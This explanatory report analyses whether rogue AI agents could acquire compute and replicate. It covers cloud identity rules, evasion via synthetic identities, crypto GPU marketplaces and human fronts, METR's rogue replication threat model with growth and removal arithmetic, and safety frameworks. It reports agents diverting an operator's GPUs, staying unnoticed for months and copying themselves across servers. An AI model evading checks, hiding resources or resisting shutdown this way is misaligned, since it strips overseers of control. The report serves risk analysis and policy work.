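| US rule | Whose identity matters | Status in December 2026 | Effect on an agent renting a few servers |
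|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Apparently not final | Would require a check, unless the account holder is American |
| January 2026 chip-export rule | Remote users of certain chips exported to China | Final | None, unless it rents those chips |
| November 2026 interim rule | Large users based in China, other embargoed countries or Macau | In force | None at this scale |

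The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that develop, sell or use AI systems, but it has no general requirement for cloud companies to find out who is renting their machines.

### How much an identity check can catch

A person can claim a false identity by using someone else's stolen details, a forged document, or a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details into a person who does not exist. With a synthetic identity, there is no impersonated person who might eventually complain.

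AI probably makes all of this harder to detect, since models can now produce convincing documents, faces and voices. An agent would also have to lie on the form, which not every model was willing to do in Andon Labs' trial with real businesses.

A provider can make its check stricter, but honest customers bear most of the inconvenience because there are so many more of them. Suppose that a million people open accounts and 1,000 of them use false identities. A check that catches 90% of false identities and wrongly rejects 1% of honest customers would give these results:

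| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| False identities | 900 | 100 |
| Honest customers | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only about one rejection in 12 would be correct. Reviewing all 10,890 rejected applications at 20 minutes each would take 3,630 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year, and 100 false customers would still have accounts. These error rates are invented, but any provider whose customers are mostly honest faces the same problem, which is why a company might ask very little of someone renting a $10 server and save its careful checks for people who want GPUs.

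Checking only large requests is also a sensible way to deal with agents, because an agent that slipped through at sign-up would have to pass a stricter review when it requested enough hardware to run a large model. The 2024 proposal would also have required providers to recheck customers' details from time to time, which might have caught false identities that passed the first check.

Under the proposal, providers would also have reported each year how many foreign customers they had been unable to verify. These reports would not have shown how many false identities passed the checks, which is the number that matters most here. Commerce wrote that it lacked the data to put a precise value on the rule's benefits.

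### Sellers that ask few questions

Strict checks at the largest cloud companies would matter little if an agent could rent computing power elsewhere. Some marketplaces reportedly rent GPUs for cryptocurrency without asking who the buyer is. If so, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet could rent GPUs without a bank account or an identity check.

The Commerce Department's concern that resellers might not track identity makes this easier to believe. The 2024 proposal would have covered US providers and the resellers of their services, but not the foreign subsidiaries of US companies, and it would not have directly regulated foreign companies that rent out their own machines.

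Such sellers may well lack the computing capacity an agent would need. A marketplace that pools GPUs from many small owners may have plenty of single GPUs but not 32 linked closely enough to run Kimi K3. Large linked clusters are expensive, and while GPUs are scarce, their owners can rent them to customers who sign long contracts.

Reliability is another problem, because an owner can withdraw a machine at any time and a buyer with no legal identity can't sue for a refund. Whoever controls the hardware may also be able to inspect or copy what runs on it. An agent could reduce some of these risks by keeping copies on other machines, but it would have to pay for each one.

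These objections are strong for large models but weak for small ones. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre GPU, and an agent that uses a hosted model needs none. One careless seller could be enough to supply what such agents need, whatever the rest of the industry does.

### When a person or company fronts for an agent

An identity check establishes who holds an account, but not who or what decides how it is used. A real person can open an account with entirely true details and then let an agent run it.

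The 2024 proposal shows how hard this is to fix by requiring more disclosure. It would have required foreign companies to name anyone with substantial control over them, but it defined such an owner as an individual, meaning a human being. A provider could have correctly identified all of these owners and still not have known that an agent was making the decisions. The November 2026 rule has the same limitation. Tracing ownership can reveal that a company in Singapore belongs to one in Beijing, but not that an agent is running it, because an agent does not own shares.

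A person might front for an agent out of conviction, for money, or without realising that the client is an AI. Agents can already recruit people, as Luna did for its shop, although Andon Labs provided the money and legal identity. A company could become a front by accident if its own agent used the company's cloud account for something nobody had approved. An established company is the most useful front because it may already have a high quota, a long record of paying its bills and GPUs booked in advance.

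Reviews of large requests may still help, because a small business that suddenly wants 32 GPUs has to give a reason. Monitoring for abuse may also help. Identity records are useful only after somebody has become suspicious, when investigators can use them to find a person who can be questioned and prosecuted. That person can also close the account, so an agent that has escaped its operator by relying on a front now depends on the front instead.

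## METR's 2024 forecast of how far a rogue agent could grow

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, from November 2024, considers how many machines rogue AI agents could end up with if they kept spreading after getting a first server. METR later defined rogue replication as the ability of AI systems to acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown.

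### The argument and its sizes

METR's argument has five premises:

1. The weights of a capable model get out, through a release, a leak or a theft.
2. Agents running on that model earn more than they spend.
3. They turn the money into GPUs.
4. They hide most of those GPUs from the authorities.
5. They repeat the process until there are a great many of them.

METR looked for a decisive barrier to a rogue agent's growth and did not find one. This is a weaker claim than predicting that such growth will happen, since even if each of the five premises were 80% likely given the earlier ones, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all five hold.

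METR's estimates are rough. It estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the takings from one existing type of fraud. It also estimated that consumer gaming GPUs alone made up about 10% of the computing power then used to run models.

The authors disagreed about whether relatively weak agents would reach the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. Hyperstack's price for running Kimi K3 works out at $2 per GPU per hour, so renting that many would cost

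10,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $175 million a year

The revenue in METR's forecast would therefore cover the hardware, if agents actually earned it. An operation with 10,000 GPUs would be large for a criminal enterprise but small for an AI company. The GPUs could hold 312 installations of Kimi K3 like Hyperstack's, or 10,000 copies of a model that fits on one GPU.

The disagreement matters because replication adds most to the danger when agents are weak. A very strong model could do serious harm from inside the company that built it, without obtaining any GPUs of its own.

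### The premises and the evidence since

| Premise | What people had observed by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weights get out | Developers have released strong models such as Kimi K3 on purpose, but no agent is known to have taken a closed model's weights outside a test. |
| Agents earn money | All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' real trial lost money, though the trial did not cover crime. |
| They obtain GPUs | ROME diverted GPUs that its operator already had, but no agent is known to have acquired a GPU cluster of its own. |
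| They hide | Some activity by OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for months, but METR found early in 2026 that agents inside AI companies could not hide a sizeable deployment from an active investigation. |
| They multiply | A model copied itself across three further servers in Palisade's laboratory chain, but only onto machines with deliberate security flaws. |

The evidence is thinnest for the premise about money, because METR counted on criminal income.

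### Profit and removals

The number of copies depends on what they earn and how fast people remove them. Suppose that agents spend everything they earn on rent for the next month, and that defenders remove a fixed share of installations each month. Then

installations next month = installations now × (income ÷ cost) × (1 − share removed)

The table shows how long one installation would take to become 312, the number that 10,000 GPUs could hold. The rates are invented.

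| Income ÷ cost | No removals | 10% removed a month | 25% removed a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 32 months | 75 months | Never |
| 1.5 | 14 months | 19 months | 49 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 10 months | 14 months |

Defenders can stop the growth without finding every copy. They have to remove 17% of installations a month if agents earn 20% more than their costs, and half if agents earn twice their costs.

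Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, started a debate on the Alignment Forum with a simpler version of this reasoning in May 2024, half a year before METR's analysis. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that growth depends on whether an agent can steadily earn the $1 an hour that a GPU might cost. If it can, the number of copies grows exponentially. Segerie expected the number to level off at some point, but thought the agents could still persist like an endemic virus.

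### Policing the sale of servers

Participants in the debate disagreed about whether governments could keep GPUs away from rogue agents. One expected crime to be hard to stop but thought it would be relatively easy to stop agents from paying for compute. Another replied that governments would then have to control who buys and rents eight-GPU servers, which seemed difficult. A third thought trying to deny agents every GPU was hopeless, because so many are already privately owned around the world and some countries would keep their rules lax.

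Controls on large, purpose-built clusters might not be enough either. One participant estimated what it would take to run a model of about 10 trillion parameters on 20 eight-GPU servers joined by an ordinary data-centre network. The servers would have to pass on about 32 kilobytes for each token, so a link carrying a gigabyte a second could handle at most 30,000 tokens a second. He called this borderline but thought it would probably work. A slower connection, or a model that uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token, would make it harder.

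US policy since then has done little about single servers, because the 2024 proposal for identity checks apparently never became final and the November 2026 rule covers only much larger users. The sceptics of policing were right about the rules governments would adopt over the next two years. Their argument is weaker for 10,000 GPUs than for eight, because agents would have to get past many sellers and keep paying them all, and any of those transactions could lead someone to ask questions.

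### Competition with lawful buyers

The main objection in the debate was that rogue agents would fall behind the leading AI companies, because they would have to improve as fast with far less compute while hiding from the police. The commenter who raised it thought superintelligent systems could manage this, but that the danger from models of roughly human ability was overrated.

One commenter replied that agents good at hacking could have more compute than the AI companies, perhaps by taking over more than 90% of the internet. That figure seems far too high as a measure of useful compute, since Air and colleagues point out that few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. Another commenter suggested that the agents could steal the companies' progress instead of matching it. This is more plausible, but the agents would have to break into some of the best-guarded systems in the industry.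 Even a participant who thought rogue agents would be hard to eradicate did not claim that they could get 5% of the world's GPUs.

A better reply was that rogue agents might not need to keep up, because they would carry on if governments decided AI development had become too dangerous and slowed it. One participant guessed that powerful rogue AIs could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. The objector answered that governments able to agree on a slowdown could also agree to restrict rogue agents' access to compute. That would help, but the agents could be anywhere, while a slowdown involves a few known companies.

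Competition from lawful businesses could also reduce the rogue agents' income. A commenter on Segerie's post expected companies to let their own agents rent servers and start new copies, while people could still switch them off. Such companies would expand until the price of AI services fell to the cost of the compute. In the formula above, income divided by cost would then be close to 1, and the rogue population would shrink as soon as defenders removed any of it.

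This argument is strong for honest work but weaker for crime, because lawful companies do not compete there. But human criminals do, and they can run agents too. People who already resell stolen access to AI models would compete with a rogue agent for the same victims.

### The response once people noticed

Segerie expected the first self-replicating agents to be rather dumb and thought that society might stop them if they caused enough disruption. He worried more about agents that could adapt. He estimated a 60% chance that these would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control, and proposed a non-proliferation treaty to prevent it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that copies which evade detection and earn money most efficiently would displace the others, but it cites Segerie's work in the same passage, so it is not independent support.

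Selection of this kind needs many copies, differences among them, and time. Defenders could slow it by keeping the population small. There would also be little variation to select on if all the copies had the same fixed weights, although agents could still differ in their instructions, notes and software.

One participant in the debate accepted that the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply once it took the threat seriously. He expected their position to worsen as manufacturers and sellers handled new chips more carefully. But he thought that dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each with its own security, might survive a determined effort to remove them, as insurgencies and hacker networks have. His opponent replied that a larger operation is easier to detect. Both could be right, and the likely outcome would then be a small population of rogue agents that lasts a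 long time.

Others doubted that governments would respond so firmly. One commenter thought it about 60% likely that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs, and considered any estimate above 70% unjustified.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. After an unreleased model got into outside systems, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). About a month later, Transluce still found traces of apparent activity by OpenAI's agents on outside websites. OpenAI owned the GPUs its agents ran on, so it was far better placed to stop them than a government would be to stop agents spread across several countries.

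The same events support another of the objector's points. He worried more about the millions of models that people would deploy deliberately, including on sensitive tasks, than about agents struggling to survive on their own. The most serious incidents of 2026 involved AI companies' own agents, which the companies were paying to run.

### Why METR gave replication tests a lower priority

According to the same commenter, evaluators first used autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly tracked other dangers and was easier to measure. People later began to treat it as a threat in its own right. Other tests can also track general ability. METR gave replication-specific tests a lower priority and has relied more on long programming tasks, which also bear on whether AI could speed up AI research.

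In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still named rogue replication as one of two key precursors to an AI takeover, along with AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. METR assessed both by measuring the model's "time horizon", the number of hours a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR extended the trend on pessimistic assumptions and projected a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It treated 20 hours as a rough upper limit and judged that replication would require more than that. Agents with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half the time at tasks such as setting up a model so that it keeps running through hardware failures. They would also face opponents that the benchmark leaves out, such as fraud investigators, and METR had found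 that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than in tests. OpenAI had to approve the publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

This reassurance covered only the six months to May 2026. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a time horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes would reach 20 hours in just under three doublings, around November 2026. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, an agent would need to be able to complete tasks that take weeks in order to replicate. A time horizon of two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take another two doublings, until the summer of 2027.

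These dates may be too late for setting up servers and other work that agents can easily check, since METR already found agents strong at such work in early 2026. Skill at hiding may improve more slowly than the time horizon suggests, because an agent cannot check whether an investigator has noticed it.

### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Few developers have a threshold for replication, which would commit them to stronger safeguards once a model could replicate.

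METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Only Magic, which develops programming models, listed autonomous replication as a threat with its own threshold. A model would reach that threshold if, given its own weights and told to do so, it could keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies. This covers most of METR's 2024 argument but assumes the first premise, about the weights. Naver and xAI had broader categories for loss of control, and Microsoft had one for advanced autonomy.

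Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included a category for autonomy, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). By version 3.0, in September 2025, the company had replaced that category with others, including one for misalignment. Version 3.1 merged the misalignment category with the one for AI research in April 2026, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic had downgraded replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint" in 2024.

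OpenAI moved replication to its "Research Categories" in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these as areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. The framework's definition of replication covers an AI's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". The argument for this exclusion is that an agent able to spread by hacking should already trigger the cybersecurity threshold, which GPT-6 Astra has triggered. But an agent that paid for its servers might not trigger any threshold.

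*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the change, objects that OpenAI worries about replication only when it can identify a specific danger that comes with it. The commentary argues that it is a mistake to defend only against threats one can describe in detail. METR's analysis lends this objection some support, because the harm would depend on what the agents did after multiplying, which is hard to specify in advance.

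Regulation has kept attention on the subject. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists self-replication among possible sources of loss of control, and companies that sign it must define measurable levels of that risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet such requirements, has three levels. The highest would include, for example, a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory. It was preparing a new version of its main framework in August, and in late September it was still working on rules for *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

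OpenAI's highest level would give little warning of the agents that METR's researchers disagreed about, because to reach it a model must also surpass the most expert humans at most complex projects. Relatively weak agents could fill 10,000 GPUs without coming close to that standard.
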